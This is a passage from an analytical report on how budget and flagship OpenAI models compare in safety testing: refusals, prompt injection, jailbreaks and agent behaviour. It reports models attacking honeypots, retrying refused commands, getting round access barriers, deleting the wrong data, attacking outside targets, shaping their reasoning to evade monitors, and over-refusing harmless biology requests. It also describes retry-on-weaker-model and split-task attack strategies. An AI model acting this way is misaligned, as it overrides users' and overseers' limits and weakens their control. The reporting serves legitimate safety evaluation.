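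New York's legislature tried to close that gap with the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. As passed, the act also covered cheap models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. The distillation clause passed in June may therefore not reflect what the amended law requires of a small model.

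Both state laws target catastrophic harm. A company could comply fully with both and still sell a budget model without publishing how often the model refuses harmful requests or follows instructions hidden in a web page.

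## GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna: three tiers in one safety report

OpenAI published refusal and prompt-injection scores for its cheapest GPT-5.6 model beside those of the flagship, which Google has not done for Flash. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, covers the flagship Sol, the mid-priced Terra and the budget model Luna. The three models came out together and were given many of the same tests, so differences in release date and test prompts affect this comparison much less than the Claude and Gemini ones. Their prices were closer together than those of OpenAI's current tiers. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-5.6* lists launch prices of $5 per million input tokens for Sol and $1 for Luna.

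OpenAI published a second card on 6 August, when it released updated versions of Sol and Luna for everyday ChatGPT use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) explains that they replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, with Sol going to Plus and Pro subscribers and a new default model, evidently Luna, to people on the free and Go plans. The July versions stayed in use in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Sol and Luna therefore each have two versions, and the tiers' ranking sometimes differed between July and August.

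### How OpenAI ran the tests

OpenAI's main content test uses conversations that resemble difficult examples from real ChatGPT traffic. Because nearly every model was passing its older tests, OpenAI built this one around cases where its existing models had not given ideal answers. The score is the share of answers that contain no content that OpenAI's policies disallow. Models fail far more often on these prompts than in ordinary use.

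OpenAI switches off its system-level safeguards for this test, so the scores measure the safety of the models themselves. In August it ran Sol and Luna at the lowest reasoning effort available in ChatGPT, because most people use that setting. This makes the comparison between them fairer, but the results apply less to subscribers who raise Sol's reasoning effort. For tests of dangerous abilities, OpenAI used maximum effort to find out how capable the models could be.

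### Disallowed content

The table gives the share of acceptable answers in August. GPT-5.5 Instant is the June version, the one that Sol and Luna replaced.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 96.7% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 98.7% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Extremism | 94.3% | 90.6% | 92.5% |
| Hate | 96.5% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
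| Self-harm | 93.7% | 93.4% | 93.2% |
| Gore | 82.7% | 76.5% | 86.5% |
| Sexual content | 97.0% | 91.4% | 97.4% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 93.9% | 92.2% | 96.6% |

Luna scored higher on extremism, gore and the two sexual categories, and Sol scored higher on the other four. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts or report a significance test between the two models, but it does compare each with GPT-5.5 Instant. Sol scored significantly lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on gore and sexual content. Luna's only significant difference was a higher score on gore.

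Two of the gaps between Sol and Luna are therefore probably real. On gore, one model scored above GPT-5.5 Instant and the other below it, leaving them 10 points apart. On sexual content, Sol scored 5.6 points below GPT-5.5 Instant, a significant difference, and slightly further below Luna. The 4.4-point gap on sexual content involving minors is harder to judge because GPT-5.5 Instant's score lies between Sol's and Luna's, and neither differed significantly from it.

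The remaining five gaps are all under two points. The extremism gap may be a single answer. Every extremism score in the July and August tables matches a whole number of acceptable answers out of 53, which suggests that the set has 53 prompts. If so, Sol gave 48 acceptable answers and Luna 49. The August hate scores fit a set of 57 prompts, with Sol ahead by one answer.

Gore is also one of the less dangerous categories, because OpenAI's gore policy covers only graphic or gratuitous content and a different category covers help with violence. For sexual content, OpenAI adds a system-level filter meant to keep graphic erotic text from reaching users, so ChatGPT users should see less of Sol's weakness than the table suggests.

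In July the gore ranking was reversed, with Sol at 70.8%, Terra at 60.0% and Luna at 58.5%. Model size is unlikely to explain a lead that reverses within a month, and differences in training or reasoning effort are more plausible causes. Sol scored lowest of the three tiers in six of the eight categories in July, though mostly by a point or two.

Differences were similarly small on other content tests. Sol and Luna scored within 1.3 points of each other on each of six August tests of how the models treat users under 18, which covered subjects such as eating disorders and age-restricted goods. On harmful requests that include an image, the largest gap was on extremism, where Luna scored two points lower.

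OpenAI also measures how well the models refuse dangerous biology and cybersecurity requests. In July the three tiers were within 1.5 points of each other on every measure. In August Luna scored 1.7 points below Sol on both sets of biology requests. On cybersecurity requests drawn from real use, Luna failed 2.6% of the time and Sol 0.1%, but on synthetic requests Sol failed more often, at 1.8% compared with Luna's 0.3%. The real requests are the better guide to ordinary misuse, but without the number of prompts it is hard to know how much weight to give either result.

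### Long conversations, medical questions and facts

A model may handle one difficult message well and still go wrong over a long conversation, so OpenAI tests each model in extended conversations with simulated users about mental health, emotional reliance on the chatbot and self-harm. The first three rows show the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. HealthBench Professional scores models on tasks that clinicians bring to them.

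| Measure | Sol, July | Terra, July | Luna, July | Sol, August | Luna, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 95.3% | 97.6% | 95.7% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm | 85.6% | 94.7% | 90.5% | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| HealthBench Professional | 60.5 | 57.7 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 44.1 |

Sol and Luna were within a point of each other on all three kinds of conversation in August. The largest difference between tiers was on self-harm in July, when 14.4% of Sol's messages broke policy, compared with 5.3% of Terra's. The August Sol did significantly worse on self-harm than GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 96.7%. OpenAI did not see a matching increase in bad answers when it tried the model with real users, and it promised to investigate the discrepancy.

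thezvi doubts that a higher score on the mental-health tests is always better. The tests count policy violations, and a model can avoid those by being too cautious to help someone in danger. A low score is still a reason to read the transcripts, which OpenAI has not published with the scores.

Size matters more on HealthBench Professional, where Luna trailed Sol by almost 10 points in August. OpenAI deducts points for long answers, but this doesn't explain the gap, because both models' answers averaged roughly 2,900 characters. In July the gap was less than half as large. The low reasoning effort in August may have hurt Luna more than Sol, since a smaller model has less knowledge to draw on when it answers quickly. On the general version of HealthBench, Luna was only 1.7 points behind.

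People on the free plan still got a better source of health information than before, because GPT-5.5 Instant had scored 38.4 on HealthBench Professional. Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three of OpenAI's prompt sets. Luna matched that on difficult medical, legal and financial questions, but made only about 30% fewer errors on the other two sets. On those two, Luna made about 70 errors for every 100 that GPT-5.5 Instant made, compared with about 40 for Sol.

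### Prompt injection

In July OpenAI tested all three tiers with known attacks hidden in the output of connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as email. Sol and Terra resisted 100% of them after rounding, and Luna resisted 99.9%. OpenAI also aimed stronger attacks at web search and function calling, which lets a model operate other software. Terra, the mid-priced model, did best, resisting 94.6% of these. Sol, the flagship, resisted 91.0%, only slightly more than the budget model, Luna, at 89.7%. All three did much better than GPT-5.4, which had resisted 69.7%.

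The August card has less information on Luna. Its prompt-injection table covers only connectors and gives a score for Sol but not for Luna. OpenAI writes that both models perform on par with earlier Instant models.

OpenAI also added a harder test to the July card on 3 August, using attacks from GPT-Red, a model trained only to find weaknesses in other models. According to The Decoder, GPT-Red attacks while other models defend, and both sides improve. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful injection against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

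TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranked instructions. Indirect attacks, which are hidden in material that an agent reads, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. These rates are averages over single attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 15 tries would succeed at least once about 44% of the time against Sol and 36% against Luna.

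Luna was the most resistant tier in the GPT-Red results, but a comparison by Anthropic found the other GPT-5.6 models less robust than Sol. Schneier (2026) reproduces the comparison in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. On an indirect-injection benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol and 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5. Anthropic benefits from showing that its model beats OpenAI's, but it has little to gain from ranking Luna below Sol.

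The two tests use different attacks, which may explain why their results differ. OpenAI feeds GPT-Red's findings back into training, so the GPT-5.6 models may be especially good at resisting the kinds of attack GPT-Red uses most. Luna's lower rate may also partly reflect weaker skills. In either case, a difference of less than one percentage point is too small to justify choosing Luna over Sol for its resistance to injection.

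### Jailbreaks

In OpenAI's jailbreak test, attackers adapt and escalate over several turns, using strategies from the company's own security exercises. OpenAI plots how the model's worst-case rate of successful defense declines as the attacker's budget increases.

In July OpenAI described Sol as similar to GPT-5.5 Thinking, and in August it described both Sol and Luna as comparable to recent predecessors. OpenAI calls the curves "directional rather than definitive". At high budgets the automated grader also has to withstand every attack, so those results vary more. The August finding is evidence against a severe drop in Luna's jailbreak resistance, but a moderate gap between Luna and Sol is still possible.

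OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of GPU time to search for universal jailbreaks against Sol. With blocking switched off, the best jailbreak it found let an attacker complete 83.0% of tasks on a cybersecurity benchmark, about the same as Sol's score without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the rate was 10.0% at first and fell to zero after OpenAI fixed the weakness. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its own tests, often within hours, and expects further testing to find more. OpenAI's figures are for Sol, so they don't establish how well Luna's lighter safeguards would hold up.

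### Protecting a user's files

Luna's clearest disadvantage is in agent work. OpenAI gives each model a coding task in a workspace containing the user's changes and checks whether the model overwrites them.

| Measure, July | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided overwriting the user's changes | 88% | 83% | 81% | 73% |
| Avoided overwriting and completed the task correctly | 44% | 44% | 37% | 32% |

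The test is deliberately difficult, so Luna wouldn't necessarily destroy data in a quarter of ordinary tasks. But it failed to protect the changes about 1.6 times as often as Sol, and OpenAI concludes that its larger models generally do better at this on complex tasks. thezvi is more worried that even Sol did worse than GPT-5.5. OpenAI previously relied on cautious instructions to protect files, but it trained the GPT-5.6 models to protect them instead.

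The three tiers asked for permission almost equally often. When operating a computer, they all asked for confirmation at least 98% of the time before financial transactions and important messages, and 93% or 94% of the time in other cases where confirmation was needed. Asking before spending money is a fairly simple rule for a model to learn, but protecting files requires keeping track of who changed what over a long task, and a less capable model is more likely to lose track. Developers who give routine coding work to a cheap subagent therefore have a good reason to keep backups.

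### Why OpenAI treats Luna as High

OpenAI treats all three models as High in both biology and cybersecurity. In biology, High means a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. In cybersecurity, it means a model removes obstacles to attacks at scale, for example by automating them from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.6 was the first OpenAI family in which the smaller, faster models reached High in any category.

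The biology decision is based on four tests of laboratory knowledge. In August, both Sol and Luna scored above OpenAI's warning level on three of them. Luna scored higher than Sol on a test of practical knowledge that people usually learn only by doing the work, at 83.0% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct.

Sol was further ahead in cybersecurity. In August OpenAI tested the models on simulated networks, with 16 tries at each. Sol succeeded at least once on 10 of 12 networks, and Luna on 8 of 13. Luna also fell below the High warning level on a test of attacking web applications. OpenAI still treated it as High, a cautious choice given that Luna had passed the warning level on another set of hacking challenges.

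OpenAI used the sibling argument only to rule out the next level, Critical. Sol could not produce a working exploit of critical severity against well-defended software. Terra and Luna are weaker than Sol on related tests, so OpenAI concluded that the two smaller models could not produce one either. This is a safer use of the argument than Google's comparison of 3.6 Flash with 3.1 Pro, because Sol did better than both smaller models on the hacking challenges.

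### How much work each tier received

All three models took the same basic tests, but OpenAI did much of the more demanding work on Sol.

| Test or safeguard, July | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, health, file-protection and injection tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deployment simulation | Yes | No | No |
| Test of whether written reasoning reveals bad behaviour | Yes | No | No |
| Test of whether the model can control its written reasoning | Yes | Yes | No |
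| Direct test for Critical cyber ability | Yes | No | No |
| Outside tests of capabilities and alignment | Yes | No | No |
| Activation classifiers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Topic classifier and safety reasoner | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Before a model is released, deployment simulation estimates how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI takes a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who allow it to use their data, and removes the last answer from each. Sol writes a new answer, and an automated grader labels it. OpenAI does the same with GPT-5.5, so that errors in the method affect both models alike. The simulated rates for GPT-5.5 typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2.

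The simulation predicted that Sol would produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, while disallowed answers on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. Rates this low don't show up in a test of a few dozen hard prompts, but they can still mean many disallowed answers on a service as large as ChatGPT.

A second simulation replayed coding work done inside OpenAI. Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without approval. In one real case, it could not find the three virtual machines a user had asked it to delete, so it deleted three others. thezvi puts the rate of bypassing restrictions at about one in 400 tasks and argues that this is not low.

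OpenAI says it ran the content simulation on Sol alone because it is still expanding the technique. Sol's results can set an upper limit on the family's dangerous abilities, but not on its everyday misconduct. Terra did much better than Sol on self-harm conversations, and Luna did worse at protecting files, so Sol's simulated rates are a poor guide to theirs. Luna became the default for free users in August, but the August card has no deployment simulation for it. Generating answers would have cost less with Luna than with Sol, although OpenAI would still have had to pay for grading.

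The tests of written reasoning matter because OpenAI relies on monitors that read it. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide a bad plan from those monitors. When the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, Sol shaped it as requested 1.3% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.5 at 0.4%. Terra's ability to do this stayed low. If the ability grows with model size, Luna might be easier to monitor than Terra, but OpenAI did not test Luna.

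### What protects Luna in use

When OpenAI previewed the GPT-5.6 family in June, it announced its "most robust safety stack to date" for Sol. Luna got most of the same layers, including refusal training and account reviews. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a second model, called a safety reasoner, decides whether to block the answer.

Luna lacks the activation classifiers that Sol and Terra have. On those two models, the classifiers work alongside an updated version of the older topic classifier to help decide which conversations the safety reasoner should look at. In higher-risk uses, they can also pause an answer midway. Luna has only the updated topic classifier to help select conversations, and it has no equivalent way to pause an answer.

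OpenAI says it matches each model's safeguards to its capabilities. That is a reasonable basis for giving Luna lighter cyber protection, because Luna is clearly weaker than Sol at cyber tasks. It is less convincing for biology, where the two models' laboratory scores were close. Practical constraints may also have contributed, because models differ in their internal states and OpenAI has to train and tune a separate set of activation classifiers for each one.

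The effect of leaving them out is hard to estimate. On a difficult test set, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of cyber cases, but OpenAI doesn't break these figures down by model. On Sol and Terra, a conversation goes to the safety reasoner if any classifier flags it. Luna's system has fewer classifiers, so it has fewer chances to catch a dangerous conversation and send it to the safety reasoner, which can block only the conversations it receives. The August versions kept the same safeguards as the July ones.

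### Retrying a blocked request on a weaker model

OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on its earlier models. Sol's safeguards also block some legitimate work, so OpenAI lets people in ChatGPT and Codex retry a prompt on a less capable model. Anthropic has a similar fallback from Claude Fable 5 to an Opus model.

The effect of a fallback on risk depends on what the provider would do without it. It adds some risk compared with a flat refusal, because an attacker gets another chance. But a provider that can only refuse will face pressure to loosen its filters, since most people who trigger them may be doing nothing wrong. A fallback lets the provider keep strict filters on the flagship while ordinary users still get an answer. This is worth the added risk if the weaker model is useful for ordinary work but much less useful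 for an attack.

OpenAI's results support that trade for complex cyberattacks. Sol got past the security software in one simulated network and took over a server in another by analysing its program file, while Luna failed at both. The case for the trade would be much weaker in biology, where Luna's laboratory knowledge is close to Sol's and Luna has fewer filters.

The fallback to Opus serves legitimate users better, but it leaves an attacker with a stronger model. The later Opus 5.5, for example, was far ahead of Haiku 5.5 in Anthropic's tests of multi-stage cyber operations. A provider that falls back to a model as strong as Opus therefore has to rely on that model's own filters, whereas the limited skill of a model like Haiku provides part of the protection.

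An attacker could also split the work, using the flagship for steps that look innocent and the weaker model for those the flagship's filters block. Filters that check one conversation at a time may miss this. OpenAI's account reviews could catch the pattern if a blocked request still counts against the account after the user retries it on another model.

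## The GPT-6 family: a free default model and a cheap model at the highest cyber threshold

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its flagship, on 3 September 2026. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that users on the free and cheapest paid plans would not get it. The mid-range GPT-6 Sol and the budget model GPT-6 Luna followed on 22 September, and Luna reached free ChatGPT users in October. Late that month OpenAI added GPT-6.1 Terra, which cost a tenth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra but had the same Critical cybersecurity rating.

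OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers Astra in its main text and Sol and Luna in an appendix. OpenAI writes that the two cheaper models had the same types of data and training as Astra. It also tested all three within a few weeks, so differences between them are more likely to come from their tier than from their release dates.

### Luna beside Sol and Astra

The table gives results for the models without system-level safeguards. The percentages are shares of attacks resisted or requests handled properly, and the two HealthBench rows are scores out of 100. Higher is better in every row.

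| Measure | Astra | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, high-risk biology | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Jailbreaks, severe biology | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Jailbreaks, moderate violence | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Jailbreaks, severe violence | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Jailbreaks, cyber | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |
| Severe biology requests | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Dual-use biology requests | 97.0% | 98.0% | 96.2% |
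| Harmless biology requests not refused | 97.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Cyber requests from real chats | 97.0% | 95.7% | 95.1% |
| Cyber requests, synthetic agent tasks | 99.2% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Cyber requests, partly synthetic agent tasks | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.7% |
| HealthBench Professional | 64.7 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
| HealthBench | 58.3 | 53.2 | 54.5 |

Luna's weakest results are on jailbreaks. High-risk biology attacks succeeded against it 26.2% of the time, compared with 14.2% for GPT-6 Sol and 2.7% for Astra, so Luna's rate was almost ten times Astra's. Attacker models such as GPT-Red wrote these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and the prompts succeeded 94.2% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing the two generations therefore exaggerates the progress between them, and the comparison within GPT-6 is fairer. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce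 training data, so the models could not resist those prompts simply by having seen that attacker's work in training.

Luna did better than Sol on cyber jailbreaks, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher jailbreak scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. Consistent with this, Luna refused 4.2% of harmless biology requests, compared with 3.6% for Sol, 2.2% for Astra and 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI says that across its wider set of prompts the GPT-6 models refuse harmless requests less often than their predecessors did, so the increase seems to be specific to biology.

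The clearest decline is on cyber requests taken from real chats. Luna's failure rate rose from 1.4% in GPT-5.6 to 4.9% in GPT-6, and Sol's rose from 1.7% to 4.3%. OpenAI calls these regressions modest and notes that refusal is only one layer of protection. This defense is weaker for Luna than for Sol, because OpenAI gave both models the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts, and GPT-5.6 Luna had no activation classifiers.

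Luna has caught up with Sol in health. In July, GPT-5.6 Luna scored almost five points below GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional, but GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol both score 60.8. Both GPT-6 models scored lower than their predecessors on the general version of the test, and OpenAI links the drop to their much shorter answers.

On several other tests, OpenAI compares each model only with its predecessor. Luna and Sol performed about as well as their GPT-5.6 predecessors on disallowed content, on requests that include images, and in long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Both made substantially fewer factual errors and resisted prompt injection much better. Astra failed on 0.21% of GPT-Red's indirect injection attempts, compared with 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

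### Teenagers and the free version

The under-18 tests matter more for Luna than for a model that only subscribers can use. They cover sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, self-harm, gore, age-restricted goods, and dangerous challenges. Many of the prompts come from difficult real conversations, and OpenAI runs the tests with its teen protections on. The scores therefore measure how well a model applies stricter rules when the user is known or assumed to be a minor.

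In September, GPT-6 Luna scored higher than GPT-5.6 Luna in five of the six categories and lower on self-harm, though the drop was not statistically significant. GPT-6 Sol improved in all six. Luna also scored lower, again not significantly, on a separate test of disallowed content that covers sexual material involving minors, whatever the user's age. If the test is as small as the August extremism set seemed to be, a real drop of several points could easily look like chance, so the lack of significance is weak reassurance.

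OpenAI protects teenagers through both model training and ChatGPT's features. It trained the models not to engage in romantic roleplay with users known or predicted to be under 18, and not to present themselves as a substitute for real relationships. ChatGPT also limits some sensitive content for teenagers, suggests breaks during long sessions and gives parents controls. A developer who builds an app on Luna through the API gets the trained behaviour, but has to supply an age signal and most of the other protections.

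OpenAI updated both models soon after launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated 7 October, is a separate card for the new versions, with its own under-18, jailbreak and health tests and an additional mental-health benchmark. The September scores may therefore not apply to the version of Luna that free users have. Sol and Luna swapped places on gore between the July and August versions of GPT-5.6, so an update like this can change which model scores higher.

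### What the agent tests measure

OpenAI's newer agent tests mostly measure whether a model stops when it should. Several of them stem from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Gulf News reports that Astra was not involved.

In one test, the agent asks to run a command and a second model, called Auto-review, refuses. The agent passes if it gives up or finds a safer alternative, and fails if it retries nearly the same command or exploits a gap in the reviewer's configuration. Another test gives the agent a very hard hacking challenge and leaves an easier target, called the honeypot, in the surrounding test system. The agent has permission to attack only the assigned target.

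In the message-board test, an agent with an ordinary browsing task can find a board where other agents appear to be posting. The posts encourage it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. The last two rows below count only runs in which the model found the board. A dash means the card gives no result.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
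|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refused command | 7.3% | 4.3% | None | None | Some, all unsuccessful |
| Attacked the honeypot | 59.6% | 19.7% | None | None | None |
| Tried to contact other agents | 84% | – | 27% | 26% | None |
| Took the unauthorised action | 52% | – | None | 11% | None |

In the GPT-5.6 generation, the larger model, Sol, attacked the honeypot three times as often as Luna. Sol's attacks usually worked, while about half of Luna's failed. A more capable model may recognise more openings or keep trying for longer. In GPT-6, neither Sol nor Luna attacked the honeypot. OpenAI says it did not build honeypots into training to prepare for this test, although it does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

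Luna's clean record on the message board is harder to interpret. Luna found the board in 76% of runs, while the other models found it in at least 96%. The results exclude the runs in which Luna didn't find the board, so it did ignore the posts it saw. But a model that explores less may also be less inclined to join a conversation, and Luna's behavior could change as it gets more capable.

A further test, Respecting Warnings, puts the agent in an office setting where it meets a barrier such as an access-denied error or a content restriction. The agent fails if it finds another way to do what the barrier was meant to prevent. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. On a slightly updated version of the test, Astra's rate was 17.4%. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Sol's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol as modest and Luna's over GPT-5.6 Luna as much larger. Most of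 the situations are low-stakes, and some of the workarounds are things a busy employee might try. Still, the best-performing flagship got around the barrier in about one in six runs, so the zeros in the table don't extend to every kind of restriction.

### Workplace tasks and outside checks

OpenAI also gives agents tasks in realistic email, messaging, sales and project-management software, with ambiguous instructions and easily confused files. It counts outcomes the user would not have wanted, such as an unauthorised payment or leaked data. Every task can be completed safely. OpenAI runs the test with and without its confirmation policy, the instructions on when the agent must ask the user before acting.

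| Share of tasks with a misaligned outcome | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without confirmation policy | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With confirmation policy | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Price is again a poor guide to how the three GPT-5.6 models rank. Terra did best, and without the policy Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tasks, more than Luna at 33.5%. The policy cut all three models' rates by more than half but barely changed Astra's. ChatGPT users get the policy by default. Developers who build their own agent on a cheap model need to write a similar one, and on these figures it could help them more than moving up a tier.

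A figure from Tenten, a site for developers, shows the same pattern on an OpenAI computer-use test. The rate of unintended behaviour fell from 22.0% with Sol, evidently GPT-5.6 Sol, to 2.4% with Astra. With Auto-review on, which has a second model check commands, the rates were 4.3% and 1.8%. Auto-review removed most of the gap between the two models, so anyone comparing scores on this test needs to know whether it was on.

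Deployment simulation, which replays past tasks with a new model, gives a better idea of how a model behaves in ordinary use. On coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks (0.063%), and GPT-6 Sol received 42 in 50,319 (0.083%). Both rates were lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which was about 0.13%. OpenAI published no simulation for Luna, although Luna has the most users who would benefit from one.

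The larger models are better at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, which is a disadvantage for safety. When OpenAI asked models to shape their reasoning in a particular way, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases with reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 23.2% for GPT-6 Sol and 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI again left Luna out. Astra also showed signs of recognising the simulation as a test in 8.8% of tasks, compared with 4.8% for GPT-6 Sol. Some of Astra's good behaviour may therefore have been a response to being tested, though its advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol remained when OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had expressed suspicion.

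### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of its flagship. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on earlier ones in some respects but did not yet meet the standard for staying within its authorised scope and permissions, or for how it reported its work to users (*OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Thanh Niên, based on AFP reporting).

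OpenAI did release its cheaper sibling, GPT-6.1 Sol, at $2 per million input tokens. The sibling argument, that a flagship's clean results imply a small model is safe too, gave no reason to expect this, because it covers only dangerous abilities. Keeping to a scope is a behaviour, and in the GPT-5.6 generation the smaller model had already kept to its scope better than the larger one on the honeypot test.

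Two reasons for the split are plausible, and both may be true. GPT-6.1 Astra may have overstepped more often than GPT-6.1 Sol, or OpenAI may have held Astra to a stricter standard because an agent that can break into well-defended systems does more damage when it oversteps. Jain's comments don't show which mattered more.

The version of Astra already on sale had the problem too. The UK AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Instructions that ruled out internet access more explicitly cut this to 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so the rate in a real one could be lower. The finding of zero honeypot attacks came from one kind of trap, so it doesn't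 rule out attacks in other situations.

OpenAI never put GPT-6.1 Astra on general sale and moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers both GPT-6.2 models.

### What the Critical threshold requires

Critical, the higher of the two cybersecurity levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, covers models that can attack well-defended systems with little or no human help. Help Net Security notes that the framework requires safeguards for such a model during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

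Astra was the first model at this level. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Sol and Luna one level lower, at High, and the difference in ability is large.

| Cyber ability test | Astra | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in large JavaScript engines | 85.4% | 66.3% | 34.2% |
| Exploiting recently disclosed flaws | 31.5% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Escaping isolated test environments | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

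The second row is the most informative, because OpenAI built that test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, which are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. On this test, the gap between Sol and Astra is far bigger than the gap between Luna and Sol. Until October, then, the cheaper GPT-6 models were also much less capable at hacking.

Terra, which costs half as much as GPT-6.1 Sol, ended that. Help Net Security reports that Terra matched GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. OpenAI offered it immediately to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and to API developers. OpenAI gives copying invoice details into accounting software as an example of a job that suits Terra.

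### Which safeguards came with Terra

According to Help Net Security, OpenAI says Terra keeps the protections built for Astra. If that covers the whole set described in Astra's system card, Terra has considerably more around it than Luna or GPT-6 Sol:

- A monitor watches for unauthorised behaviour by the model whenever it uses tools. OpenAI added this for Astra and says it takes significant computing power.
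- Activation classifiers, which Luna lacks, work alongside the topic classifier and safety reasoner that OpenAI already used on all three GPT-5.6 tiers.
- Users outside OpenAI's vetted programme cannot get help with large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities or with chaining several exploits together.
- Accounts that raise suspicion may face stricter refusals, a review or a ban.

OpenAI can't copy all of this from one model to the next. It has to train new activation classifiers for Terra, and much of the attack testing was specific to Astra. Four private firms looked for serious jailbreaks in Astra's protected version and found none that met OpenAI's criteria, but that result is weak evidence about Terra, so testers would need to repeat the work on that model.

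The protections also leave gaps, and a low price makes them cheaper to find. In one check, GPT-6 Astra's safeguards blocked 92% of exploit-development and attack-testing requests and 85% of high-risk cyber activity. An attacker can try ten requests on Terra for the price of one on Astra. Account reviews therefore matter more here than the block rate on any single request, because they are the part of the system that can detect repeated attempts.

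OpenAI initially limited another Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected, approved customers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra trained for security work. It solved 48.5% of the challenges on ExploitGym, compared with 22.1% for GPT-6 Sol and 11.6% for Luna. Because it is meant to carry out attacks for authorised testers, OpenAI can't rely much on refusals and has to screen the customers. Terra, by contrast, refuses more and is open to almost any paying user. A buyer or a regulator can't tell from the rating alone which of these arrangements a model has.

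OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 26 October, covers separate safety tests of Terra, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, under-18 use and the honeypot. IT之家's *OpenAI 公示 GPT-6.1 Terra 安全测试*, a Chinese news report that relays BleepingComputer's coverage, gives some of the results. Terra received 22 severe flags in a simulation of 48,690 coding tasks (0.045%), 42% fewer than GPT-6 Sol on the same tasks. Terra's rate was also lower than Astra's in the September simulation, but that difference could be chance, given the small counts and the different set of tasks.

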